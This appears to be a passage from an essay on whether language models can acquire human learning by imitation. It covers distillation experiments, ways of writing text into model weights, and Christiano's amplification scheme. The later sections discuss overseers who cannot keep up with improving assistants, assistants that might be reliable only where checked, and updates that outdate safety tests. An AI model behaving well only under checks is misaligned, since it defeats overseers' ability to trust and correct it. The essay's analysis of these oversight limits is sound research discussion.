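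People rarely know which explanation will suit a model, but training could help select one. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success at a task, so over long tasks it could favour notes that help later. The commenter imagined models learning to write analogies suited to themselves, to try several explanations of the same idea, and to notice when one has failed and look for another. The commenter conceded that this might be messy and very inefficient, as the human development of linear algebra was.

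Byrnes answered that the textbooks probably already contain the helpful sentence, such as the advice to think of a matrix as a transformation. He doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model with no training in linear algebra. The commenter still thought such a text might exist for some near-future model, but was slightly less confident than before. Another participant, who found Byrnes convincing, asked what would happen if the first layer had access to the last layer's output from the previous token. If that change alone would solve the problem, it is hard to see why written reasoning couldn't solve at least part of it.

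Some experiments support parts of the commenter's reply. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which the meaning of each symbol changes from one sequence to the next, so a model can work out the meanings only from the examples in that sequence. The symbols stand for members of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members, like adding hours on a clock. The models reached nearly perfect accuracy and could also handle groups they had not seen in training. The earlier parts of a sequence did make the later parts intelligible, but training had already given the models general methods for reasoning about groups, which Byrnes's test also removes.

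*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, a 2026 paper, describes a transformer first trained to carry out one step of gradient descent with each step of its reasoning. It was then trained only on the correct final answers, and it moved to the faster heavy-ball method, in which each step keeps some of the momentum of the last, though no teacher had shown it this method. The model's reasoning could therefore carry progress from one pass to the next, and the model learned a better way to use it through training. But the discovery came from changing the weights, on a narrow class of problems.

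*CL-bench* (2026) comes closer to the textbook case. Its tasks depend on material found only in the model's input, such as the laws of an invented legal system, and models can solve some of them. But *CL-bench* distinguishes the new knowledge in the input from the ability to reason with it, which the model already has, and Byrnes could accept that distinction. A model trained on thousands of real statutes already has the concepts of a law, an exception and a penalty.

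### The nearest experiments and the predictions

Byrnes wrote that nobody had run the linear algebra test. Models trained only on old texts can't be used for it, since matrices are older than most of the cut-off dates anyone would choose. The nearest substitute is *LittleLearner* (2026), in which Li, Zeller and colleagues trained a model with five billion weights on material that American children meet up to Grade 5, at about age eleven, and filtered out more advanced concepts. They then gave the model mathematics problems from higher grades. It solved 6.0 per cent of them without help and 5.9 per cent with three worked examples for each kind of problem in its input. Short explanations of the method made no difference either.

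This fits Byrnes's prediction, but it is a much weaker test than his. The explanations were only a few sentences long, and the model given them was weak, solving only about a third of the problems at its own level. Changing the weights through reinforcement learning also brought only modest gains on the harder problems, and including such problems in the training didn't make the gains larger. Fixed weights therefore can't fully explain the model's poor results.

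Other experiments found that further training can add a missing concept. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, taught small models to add and subtract without using zero as a number, although the digit appeared in answers such as 10. The models couldn't handle zero when first tested on it, but improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples. Models that had first learned ordinary English needed about half as many examples. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers filtered out most documents about the programming language Rust and later restored them. The larger model then caught up using a small fraction of the Rust text that a model normally needs. General ability evidently reduces the training data needed to learn a new subject once the weights can change. Neither experiment compared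 further training with explaining the subject in the model's input.

There is also some evidence for Byrnes's emphasis on prerequisites. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) compared two kinds of supplementary training text. Loosely related background helped models more with recalling facts from new documents, while prerequisite knowledge helped them more with drawing inferences, which they need to do to answer difficult questions that a textbook doesn't answer directly.

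Byrnes predicts that a model will fail the linear algebra test however many textbooks or pages of reasoning its input contains, and he expects fluent use of the concepts only once they are in the weights. The commenter also predicted failure for the models of the time, but thought that a later model could succeed after enough training in writing notes for itself. Failure by an ordinary model would therefore surprise neither of them. A test that separates their views would train a model to learn other unfamiliar subjects from its own notes before giving it the linear algebra books. A second copy would study the same books through changes to its weights. If only the second copy could answer the difficult questions, Byrnes would have strong support. If both failed, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the problem might lie with the model or the books, and the result would provide little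 evidence about notes.

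## The objection that imitation copies what people know and not how they learn

Byrnes's linear algebra test came up in the comments on a 2026 post that makes a broader argument. He claims that a model cannot acquire another system's way of learning by imitating what that system does. If he is right, recordings of people thinking can give a model their present knowledge and skill, but running the model for longer than the recordings will not give it what those people would have learned next.

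Byrnes uses a demanding definition of learning, and his standard examples are the human brain and game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. Such a program has one rule for choosing its next move and another for changing its own weights so that later moves are better. It can start from random weights, reach expert play and find strategies that nobody demonstrated. Byrnes thinks no system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert of 35. He adds that this doesn't mean language models are stupid or can never reach superintelligence.

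### A student that watches a learner

In his main example, the teacher is a deep Q network, a type of program from 2013 that learns to play Atari games. For each possible move, it estimates how many points will follow. After making a move it corrects the estimate. Leaving out a discount for distant rewards, the correction is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

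Here s is the position, a is the move, r is the points it earned, s′ is the next position and α is the size of the correction. Suppose the network's estimate for a move is 5 points, the move earns 1, and the best estimate from the next position is 6. The new total is 1 + 6 = 7, so with α at 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 7, to 5.2. The network makes this correction by changing its weights.

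The teacher plays Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and improves over a million updates. A second model, the student, learns to predict each of the teacher's moves. Byrnes then freezes the student's weights and has it play by making the moves it predicts the teacher would make.

The student may play well, since the recording it imitates includes the teacher's late games as well as its early ones. But over the next ten million moves, the teacher would keep changing its weights and might find tactics that are not in the recording. Byrnes predicts that the student would not find such tactics, even if all ten million moves fit into its input.

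He would expect a different result from an ideal imitation learner such as Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that needs unlimited computing power. It considers every possible program and drops those whose predictions fail. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so the method favours short programs. One of the programs is the deep Q network, including its rule for updating its parameters. After seeing enough moves, the ideal learner would make the same predictions as that program, and it would keep improving because the program does.

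Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, limited to what the transformer can compute in a forward pass under some setting of its weights. Training settles on the setting that best fits the recorded moves. With those weights fixed, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to a different network's weights. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm itself.

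He also doubts that training would find a good learning algorithm by chance. People do most of the design even in ambitious automated searches for better learning algorithms, which by his estimate choose among options that take about 100 bits to specify, roughly the information in a dozen characters of program text.

One critic replied that if the student were itself a system that can learn, the designers could supply a broad family of learning algorithms and use imitation to select the one that behaves most like the teacher. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle, though the student might have to change its weights during use. He also asked why anyone who could copy Joe's learning would bother with an elaborate scheme for combining and improving copies when they could run a million copies of Joe at 100 times normal speed. The critic answered, in part, that no recording shows how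 a person would think after a thousand years, because nobody has lived that long.

### Joe today and Joe's month of study

Byrnes uses a typical person, Joe, as his example. He thinks language models are good at imitating "Joe today" and equally good at imitating Joe after a month of learning introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But he thinks they can't imitate how Joe changes over that month.

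The claim is hard to test with category theory, because a model's training data already include textbooks on it and the questions that puzzled students ask. The model could write a believable diary of Joe's month, with a confusion in the second week that clears up in the third, even if it could have given the correct answer from the start. Byrnes therefore requires that the imitation extend to someone who spends years building a field that the training data don't contain.

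This objection leaves the basic step of Christiano's scheme intact, since a one-day worker is close to "Joe today". In the bound U ≤ K + L(T), imitation can copy K, what the worker already knows, and perhaps the little that a worker learns in a day. Byrnes allows that models might reproduce what a sealed group of geniuses could do in about a minute. His argument rules out the shortcut of recording Joe for a day and then running the copy for ten years in the hope that it will grow as Joe would have.

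A commenter worried that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have implied that a model could never imitate an expert's eight-hour day, which includes learning one's way around an unfamiliar program. Byrnes replied that the model doesn't need to learn much. He argued that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which he equates to a century of reading day and night, could do most eight-hour programming tasks by recombining what they already knew. The reply is reasonable, but it makes his claim harder to refute, because he can attribute almost any success to the breadth of the training data. A fair test would need a subject that is clearly missing from that data.

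### How many steps fit in a pass

A learning algorithm's updates depend on earlier ones. Suppose a game gives its only reward after ten moves. In the simplest version of the rule above, the first success corrects only the estimate for the tenth move. The next success corrects the estimate for the ninth, because the tenth now has a higher value, and the estimate for the first move isn't corrected until the tenth success. Extra processors don't reduce the number of successes needed, since each correction uses the result of the one before.

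Serial depth is the number of calculations that must happen one after another. One forward pass of a transformer has a serial depth of about D, the number of layers, regardless of input length. According to one commenter, the model can carry out at most on the order of D steps of gradient descent in a pass. Computer scientists place a single pass in the class TC⁰, the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve.

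Within that limit, a forward pass can contain learning. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) cites a proof that, with suitable weights, the successive layers of a simplified transformer match successive steps of temporal difference learning, the family of methods that includes the deep Q network's rule. A hundred such layers would give a hundred updates, compared with the million that Byrnes's teacher makes.

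Written reasoning lifts the formal limit, because each new token starts another pass. T tokens give a serial depth of up to

$$D \times T$$

A 100-layer model that generates 10,000 tokens performs a million layers of calculation in sequence. One update of a deep network takes several layers' worth of work, so faithfully copying the teacher's million updates would take more than 10,000 tokens, but not an unthinkable number.

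Byrnes says in a footnote that 10,000 passes with written reasoning would not change his argument. The formal limit no longer applies with that many passes, so his case has to rest on what the model can carry from one pass to the next. If the teacher has a million weights stored in 16 bits each, writing them out once would take roughly a million tokens, since a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits. Writing them out after each of a million updates would take roughly a trillion tokens.

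A student could need much less if a few words captured what was learned from the updates. In Breakout, for example, a player can dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball behind it, where it clears many bricks. One sentence can explain that trick. The timing needed to return a fast ball is much harder to write down, and a frozen student would need to have that skill already.

Byrnes thinks advanced understanding resembles the timing. The commenter who defended notes in the linear algebra discussion thinks enough of it may resemble the tunnel. In the heavy-ball experiment, written reasoning carried a learning process forward, but a short line of numbers could describe the state of that process. Neither side has comparable evidence about a whole new field.

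Other critics said that the problem Byrnes describes comes from the transformer, not from imitation. A recurrent network passes a large internal state from one step to the next, so it doesn't have a transformer's fixed depth and doesn't have to carry information forward through single tokens. Byrnes accepted that a state of a billion numbers could in principle stand in for another network's billion weights, but he strongly doubts that training would ever find such a solution, or that anyone could afford to run it.

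### Students trained on learning histories

DeepMind researchers had already tried something close to Byrnes's thought experiment. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded reinforcement learning programs while they learned and trained a transformer on the whole histories, including the early failures. The training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

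At each step of a task, the student predicts the teacher's move from what the teacher could observe and everything that had happened before. The student's penalty is 0.69 if it gave the teacher's actual move a probability of 0.5, and only 0.11 if it gave 0.9. The teacher plays better as the history goes on, so the student has to allow for that improvement to predict the teacher's next moves well.

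The simplest environment was Dark Room, a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal. The player starts in the centre, knows only its own coordinates, has 20 steps per attempt and scores a point for each step on the goal. The goal stays in the same square between attempts, and each of the 81 possible squares makes a different task. In Dark Key-to-Door, the player must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 6,561 (81²) possible tasks. In the third environment, Watermaze, the player sees a three-dimensional scene with a hidden platform. The researchers collected 2,000 learning histories for each of the first two environments and 4,000 for Watermaze.

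With its weights frozen, the student explored new tasks, found the rewards and improved from one attempt to the next. In the dark rooms it eventually matched the score of RL², an established method trained for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13 per cent. A student trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve. The input also had to be long enough, and the best results required it to hold between two and four past attempts.

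The student needed fewer attempts than its teacher to reach a good score. Laskin and colleagues trained one student on only every tenth attempt from its teacher's history, and it learned much faster than the teacher had. But the teachers had trained until they stopped improving, and their final scores were slightly higher than the student's.

An early critic offered a simpler explanation for the Dark Room results. Once an attempt has earned a reward, the student's input shows where the goal is, so the student can return there if an earlier attempt found it and wander otherwise. This would also explain why expert recordings didn't work. Experts always reach the goal, so a student trained only on their recordings gets no examples of what to do when no reward comes. The critic thought much the same of the other environments, and said that a student trained in Dark Room would have to learn a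 really different task, such as collecting keys and opening boxes, to show that it had acquired a general learning algorithm.

Laskin and colleagues' student had to generalise, since it had trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door. But a player that can walk to any square and remember where rewards appeared can handle the rest. The student also learned faster than its teachers because each teacher had to learn from scratch how to walk to a goal, while the student already knew how to reach many goals and only had to find out which one applied.

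Byrnes compares imitation to watching a friend take an hour and 20 tries to beat a video game boss, then beating it yourself in two. You have learned how to beat the boss, but that is no evidence that you have learned how your friend learns.

A later derivation makes the same point in general terms. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, show that a perfectly trained student would choose its moves according to

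$$\pi(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_t)\; P_\phi(a_t \mid x_t, M)$$

Here x is the history so far, M ranges over the training tasks and φ is the teacher's learning algorithm. The student infers from the history which task it probably faces, then does what the teacher would do at that stage of that task. In Dark Room, crossing a dozen squares without a reward rules out a dozen possible goals, and a single reward identifies the goal. The formula covers only histories like those in training, so it doesn't determine what the student would do beyond the point that any teacher reached.

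### What the follow-ups added

Much of the later work gave students longer memories. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) replaced the transformer with Mamba, a type of model that processes long histories with less computation. When someone offered this paper as evidence against him, Byrnes pointed out that none of the four learning curves in its opening figure shows the student outperforming what it had seen its teacher do.

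Ma and colleagues had the model compress old experience into a small set of internal numbers, which it updates as it goes. They tested this on a gambling task with 50 choices, then a stretch of meaningless steps, then 50 more choices. Student models trained with 50 meaningless steps still retained what they had learned when there were 200. An ordinary student model with a long input handled 50 but did much worse at 100 and 200.

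This memory is also a recurrent channel of the kind Byrnes's critics had in mind, but it did not remove the student's dependence on its teacher. In Key-to-Door, Ma and colleagues attribute the student's limited score to a teacher that played well below the optimum, and two rival methods given extra information about good play did better. The result is only weak evidence against recurrence, because finding a key and a door doesn't require a long chain of discoveries that build on one another.

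Other researchers changed the histories, for example by filtering out unhelpful parts. According to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), the distribution of training histories is the critical design choice, and models may memorise, identify the system they face or truly learn in context, depending on the data. If new tasks closely resemble the training tasks, high scores on them don't show which of these the model has done.

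### Stopping the teacher early

Byrnes suggested a test of whether a student has copied its teacher's way of learning or only its solutions. The student trains on a recording of the teacher's learning that stops well before the teacher reaches its best play. The student is then frozen and continues in the same environment. If it has copied the way of learning, its score should rise past the level at the end of the recording, much as the teacher's did. If it has copied only solutions, its score should level off near the best play it saw.

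He proposed this while discussing a 2023 paper by Kirsch and colleagues. The commenter who had raised the paper thought one of its graphs showed the result Byrnes wanted, because the student scores far above its teacher. But the graph covers only the first few dozen attempts, and the student had probably trained on much later ones, in which the teacher may have played far better. The commenter agreed that the graph was inconclusive.

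Laskin and colleagues ran a different experiment that is easily confused with this one. They filled a student's input with part of a teacher's history, sometimes from a stage when the teacher was barely better than chance, and the student improved until it was close to optimal. But the student's training data had included complete histories from other tasks, and those contained examples of good play.

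Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, came closer because they kept good play out of the data. They made artificial learning histories by replacing a trained player's moves with random ones, all of them at first and then gradually fewer. In some experiments they stopped reducing the noise early, so even the best play in the data averaged only 40 or 50 per cent of the optimum. The student still outscored the teacher, by 14.08 points to 6.36 in Dark Room, 1.74 to 1.0 in Key-to-Door and 0.92 to 0.52 in Watermaze.

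So a student can clearly outperform everything it was shown. This doesn't show that it learned as a learner would, because this teacher never learned anything during the recording. In the grid rooms, the teacher was a finished player, a program that knew where the goal was. Despite the noise, its correct move from a given square still came up more often than any other, so a student that favoured the most common moves would recover much of the original skill.

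The results with weaker teachers fit this explanation. In Key-to-Door, where the maximum score is 2, Zisman and colleagues also limited the teacher to an average of 0.6 and then 0.3. The student trained on the 0.6 teacher's data beat its teacher but struggled to find the door. The student trained on the 0.3 teacher's data learned to collect the key but did not learn about the door, which the teacher hardly ever reached in that data. A real reinforcement learner could eventually have found the door by exploring.

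One small experiment offers some evidence against this objection. A commenter on Byrnes's post trained a recurrent network to imitate 50 steps of a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines, and reported that the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. But that algorithm only has to track how often it has tried each machine and the machine's average payout, so continuing for another 50 steps means applying the same short rule to slightly larger counts.

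A convincing version of Byrnes's test would therefore use a real learner, stopped before it discovers something that its later success depends on. In Key-to-Door, the researchers could cut off every history before the teacher first opens a door. They should also compare the student with a copy of the teacher that always makes the teacher's most common move, so that filtering out noise doesn't count as learning. Because Byrnes's critics expect written reasoning to help, some students should be allowed to write notes between attempts. If a frozen student regularly found the door, Byrnes would have to reconsider. A student's failure to ever find it would count against copied learning only if the teacher, when allowed to continue, found it in a similar number of attempts.

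### Language models that see their own scores

The question also arises in a different form for ordinary language models, because developers often give them records of past attempts and hope they will learn from the results. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave models their earlier attempts at programming problems and simulated science tasks, each with a score. They then reversed, randomised or removed the scores to test whether they made any difference.

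Models performed better when they could see their past attempts than when they tried repeatedly without memory. Reversing the scores, so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best, barely reduced the improvement. In a second experiment with six models and a fixed set of past attempts, improvement depended on correct scores in only 14 of 360 model-problem pairs. Another 133 pairs improved regardless of the scores, and 213 didn't improve.

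The models were largely copying. Without a memory of the attempts, 16.3 per cent of one model's programs happened to match one of them. Showing it the attempts raised this to 34.3 per cent. Attaching scores reduced the figure to 30.5 per cent, and marking every attempt as a failure reduced it only to about 27 per cent. The model responded to scores in the right direction, but the largest effect of a score was about a seventh of the effect of showing an attempt.

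This supports Byrnes's suspicion that improvement during use can look like reinforcement learning without being it. But Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models, none with more than 100 billion weights, and gave them raw records. When they replaced the records with a written summary of what had gone wrong, the copying disappeared. Defenders of notes rely on such summaries, but Kwon and colleagues didn't measure whether they helped the models solve more problems.

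### What words leave out

Yudkowsky raised a separate difficulty in 2022, in a long list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that words trace only the surface of human thought, and that nobody can put the parts underneath into a dataset. A mathematician may write "try induction on the number of edges" without recording the ideas she had just rejected or why this one looked promising. Yudkowsky concluded that training a powerful system entirely on human words is hard and probably impossible. He made an exception for a system strong enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", but thought such a system would no longer be working as an imitation of human thought.

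The exception suggests a reply. Hidden processes affect what people write, so a model may have to learn something equivalent to those processes to predict the writing well enough. Suppose a training set contains millions of products of large numbers, such as 347 × 28 = 9,716, with no working shown. A model too small to memorise them can predict new ones only by learning to multiply. Laskin and colleagues' student model likewise had no access to its teachers' weights, but it still learned a habit of exploring that training on expert recordings had not produced.

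But the process that the model learns may differ from the original. Many procedures can produce the same visible behaviour, as the simple rule for Dark Room illustrates, and they may behave differently in situations that the data don't cover. Christiano can accept some of these differences, since his assistant doesn't have to think like the people it imitates. Reproducing intellectual development is harder, because a change that took a mathematician three years may show up in her writing only as a better choice of question.

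Short episodes and more detailed recordings would partly answer Yudkowsky's objection. Byrnes's objection would remain even if the recording captured every thought, because he doubts that a frozen student could keep learning after the recording ends.

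## The compromise of letting the system learn between rounds

A developer can keep the episodes short but train the model between them, so that each episode builds on what the model learned in earlier ones. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed a cycle in which the model learns something from the text in its input, uses it to write new training examples, trains on those and starts again.

Christiano's scheme already lets the system learn between rounds to some extent, because distillation makes lasting changes to the model's weights. In the bound U ≤ K + L(T), distillation raises K without changing T, and how far K can grow depends on what the model is trained on.

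### What the result of a game adds

AlphaGo Zero shows how much skill this kind of cycle can build. Suppose its network gives a capture a probability of 60 per cent and a quiet move 5 per cent. The program searches for 1,600 steps, finds that the capture loses a group of stones several moves later, and uses 1,000 of the steps on the quiet move. Training then pushes the network's probability for the quiet move from 5 per cent towards 62.5 per cent. In the next similar position, the search starts roughly where this one ended, so it can use its steps to look further ahead.

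The network also learns to predict who will win, so the search can judge a position without playing the game to the end. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here πₐ is the share of the search that went to move a, pₐ is the network's guess for that move, v is the predicted result and z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The sum over moves trains the network to imitate its own search. The squared term adds outside information by comparing the predicted result with the actual one. If the network predicted 0.4 and the player lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96, regardless of the search's confidence.

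Christiano's scheme keeps the imitation but has no equivalent of z, the actual result of the game in AlphaGo Zero. A model trained to predict what a team of workers would decide about a transit system gets no data on whether the trains ran on time. In the discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a commenter pointed out that somebody wins every game of Go, even when both players move at random, and that this keeps the guesses tied to reality. Another commenter suggested that the workers at the bottom of the tree provide a similar anchor, because they have no assistants and must answer from what they know. That was enough in the toy experiments, where the bottom-level answers were correct, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the workers at the bottom share with everyone above them.

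Some kinds of thought do have a z. A program passes or fails its tests, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. But checking a proof doesn't tell a mathematician whether a new definition is worth three years of work. Byrnes adds that people made progress in mathematics long before proof checkers existed, so they must have had some other way of telling good ideas from bad ones.

### The assistants grow and the overseer does not

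Each round improves the assistants, but the overseer directing them begins every episode with the same knowledge. Suppose each round teaches the assistants one more of the nine subjects that lead from arithmetic to Hessian-free optimization. An overseer who can get from arithmetic to algebra in a day can follow the assistants of round two. By round nine, the assistants are only one subject ahead of the previous round's assistants, but they are seven subjects beyond what the overseer can learn in a day.

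The overseer can still test whether a new training rule is faster than the old one without understanding either rule. But this test doesn't show whether the idea behind the faster rule is a sound basis for the next ten years of research.

The overseer could also let the assistants of round eight judge round nine, since they are only one subject behind. The assistants of round seven would judge round eight, and so on down to round two, whose ideas the overseer can check personally. The overseer then has to trust seven judgements. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are right is about 70 per cent. The overseer can test the assistants on subjects that fit into a day and hope that they are equally careful with longer ones, but training might produce assistants that are reliable only where somebody can check them.

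A developer could also let the overseer learn between rounds. The models that imitate people retain nothing from one episode to the next, but the people themselves do. A hundred of them could study for a year, with the current assistants as tutors, and then record a new set of one-day episodes. At $500 a day per person, the year of study would cost $12.5 million, a small sum compared with the $500 million for a million recorded days. The overseers would start each round with more knowledge, but they would gain it only at human speed. A project that needed thirty such rounds would take at least thirty years and would rely on the long human development that the scheme was meant to avoid.

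### Turning text into changed weights

All of this assumes that training between rounds can teach the assistants a new subject. Training a model on a text alone teaches it surprisingly little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked a model with seven billion weights questions about encyclopaedia passages without showing it the passages. It answered 32.7 per cent correctly before training on the relevant passage and 33.5 per cent afterwards.

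In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications and trains on the list. The researchers then ask it the questions without showing it the passage. The model learns to write better lists by training on the ones that helped most. Its own lists raised its score to 39.7 per cent before this step and to 47.0 per cent after two rounds of it. With lists from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, it scored 46.3 per cent.

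Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on a few puzzles that require working out a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The model chose how to vary the examples, such as by rotating or flipping them, and how to train on the results. It succeeded in 72.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent before it had learned to choose well and none when its weights stayed fixed. However, the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved them all with the best settings chosen by people.

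SEAL needs a ready-made test for every text to determine which lists helped. The model's scores on earlier passages also fell gradually as it learned new ones.

Context distillation doesn't need a ready-made test. A model usually answers well while a document is in its input, so it can act as teacher to a copy of itself that doesn't have the document. The copy trains until its answers match the teacher's. This can take more than 100 seconds for a short passage. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to predict the outcome, so that it reads a document once and directly writes the change to the weights. For each table of weights W that it alters, the change has the form

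$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one, and α sets the size of the change. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows contain 64,000 numbers in total, while a full rewrite of W would involve 16 million.

The second network produced its update in under a second. Without the passage, the updated model scored 82.5 per cent of what it scores with the passage in view. In another test, Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in filler text. The updated model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, about five times as much as it could read at once.

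*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a model with 284 billion weights. The model predicted each token of an unfamiliar document from the tokens before it. It was right 84.9 per cent of the time with the update and 63.4 per cent without, so the update removed nearly three-fifths of the errors. The test measures how well the model recalls the document's wording, which it could do without being able to use what the document explains.

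A teacher can also be given a worked demonstration. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on requests that each required the right call to a piece of software. The model got 42 per cent right on its own and all of them right when it could see a suitable demonstration. In the paper's method, one copy of the model sees the demonstration and acts as the teacher, while another writes its own attempt without it. Training then moves the second copy's choice of each token towards what the teacher would have written at that point, so the copy is corrected on its own mistakes.

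One model learned three skills in turn this way, including chemistry and medical questions, and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary training on the demonstrations, its performance on each skill dropped once it began the next. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. It answered 89 per cent of direct questions with every detail correct, and 98 per cent of indirect ones, such as which countries needed international aid that year. A model given ordinary training on questions and answers scored 80 per cent on both.

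The strongest result on forgetting comes from *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2026). A model invented questions for which a text might later be useful, answered them with the text in view, and then learned to give the same answers without it. After learning 50 new facts one at a time, the model kept 88.9 per cent of the improvement that seeing the facts would have given it, and 99.8 per cent of its performance on unrelated tests. The best older method tested kept 28.5 per cent of the improvement. In another test, models learned the documentation for 15 recently released programming packages together and kept between 45 and 80 per cent of the benefit of having it in view.

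### New facts and new concepts

Almost none of these tests required a new concept. An earthquake in 2025 is a new fact about a familiar kind of event, and a new programming package has unfamiliar commands that do familiar kinds of things. Zhang and colleagues build this limit into their measure of success:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{score after the update} - \text{score before}}{\text{score with the text in view} - \text{score before}}$$

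If a model scores 20 per cent at first, 80 per cent with the documentation in view and 68 per cent after the update, it has kept 48 of the 60 points it gained from the documentation, or 80 per cent. In the linear algebra test, Byrnes predicts that having the textbooks in view won't help with the difficult questions. The denominator would then be zero, because there would be no improvement to keep. Zhang and colleagues call this a possible "capability failure". Their method addresses only "memory failures", in which the model can use a text but loses the benefit once the text is removed.

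Self-distillation has the same dependence. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment, a model with three billion weights learned too poorly from demonstrations to be a useful teacher, and it did worse with their method than with ordinary training. Their method beat ordinary training by four points at seven billion weights and by seven points at 14 billion. When someone offered *Doc-to-LoRA* as evidence of progress, Byrnes replied that it was a cool idea but not learning in his demanding sense.

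Repeating the process might still take a model further than a single round could. The 100-layer model described earlier needs ten layers for each unfamiliar concept, so it can't answer a question thirty concepts deep. But it could work out the first ten concepts from a textbook, and an update might then store them in its weights so that they take up almost no layers. With the same textbook in view, it could then work out the next ten, and after two such updates it could reach all thirty. This is the most promising version of the compromise, because each update would change what the model can learn next.

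None of these experiments tested cumulative learning, because neither the 50 facts nor SEAL's passages built on one another. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies this as the weakest point of current language models, but argues that larger models and better training have greatly reduced forgetting. A version of the linear algebra test that updated the model's weights after each chapter would test cumulative learning directly.

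Of the experiments here, only the one by Zeng and colleagues, who trained models on arithmetic without zero, required a new concept. Neither the small models nor two models with a billion weights worked out zero unaided. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, a small model that had first learned English got more than 60 per cent of such problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90 per cent. Zero was also harder than most other digits, and the models did much better when the researchers left out the digit four or five instead.

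The researchers, who already had the concept of zero, supplied the training examples. In a closed cycle of episodes and retraining, the system would have to produce the first correct examples itself and recognise them as correct. AlphaGo Zero can do the equivalent in Go, because its search tries unfamiliar moves and the result of the game shows which ones worked. Byrnes doesn't believe a closed system of language models can invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights.

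### What the safety argument loses

Imitation appeals to people worried about safety because every step is one that a trusted person might have taken. But Byrnes points out that if retraining between rounds worked, the lasting learning would come from the program that collects data and adjusts the weights, not from imitating people. In SEAL, for example, training favours a list because it improved later answers, regardless of its other effects on the model.

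Even updates with a modest aim can have side effects. The copies trained by Shenfeld and colleagues sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text, because they had learned the phrase from their teachers. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to refuse questions about certain subjects, which it did almost perfectly, but it kept only 76 to 83 per cent of its performance on tests of general reasoning and knowledge of related subjects. In a game about household tasks, one version of their update gave a model all of the intended improvement but left it with 23 per cent of its performance on other tests.

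Updates also make earlier safety checks out of date. As *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out, the test results, outside approvals and reports from people who tried to provoke bad behaviour all apply to one set of weights. A company that updated its model every night would have to repeat those checks each time or rely on checks of a model it no longer runs.

Distillation has this problem too, since nobody can be sure what a model learned in order to match the team's answers. One commenter on the AlphaGo Zero post thought making distillation safe was probably the hardest part of Christiano's plan, and that the necessary restrictions would make it slow. The commenter guessed there was a 30 per cent chance that a developer using only safe distillation could build general AI in at most ten times the time an unrestricted developer would need. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, when he saw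 perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the basic strategy could eventually produce safe versions of the most advanced learning systems.

Christiano answers the general worry by arguing that people can choose what the training amplifies. Searching for ways to achieve some simple goal in the real world would not preserve a system's good intentions, but he thinks that letting a well-meaning system think for longer might. An overseer would then only have to confirm that each update had preserved what mattered, without following the whole history.

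The overseer could read the training material before each update, compare the model's behaviour before and after, and restore the old weights if something had gone wrong. SEAL makes the reading fairly easy, because its updates start out as plain sentences. One round of its training on passages used 50 passages with five lists each, and a person could read 250 lists in a day or two. An update from *Doc-to-LoRA* is a set of numbers, so the overseer can read the source document but not the update itself. Reading the material may not be enough in either case, since the model given instructions to refuse certain questions also got worse at neighbouring ones, although nothing in the instructions called for that.

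Overseeing updates therefore works best when the system learns new facts, which people can look up and test. It is hardest when the system learns new concepts, because an overseer with one day may not understand them well enough to know what to test. But the system has to learn new concepts if the compromise is to replace years of development.

### Where the three positions part

Christiano's supporters, critics such as Yudkowsky and Byrnes, and people who favour retraining between rounds disagree about several questions of fact:

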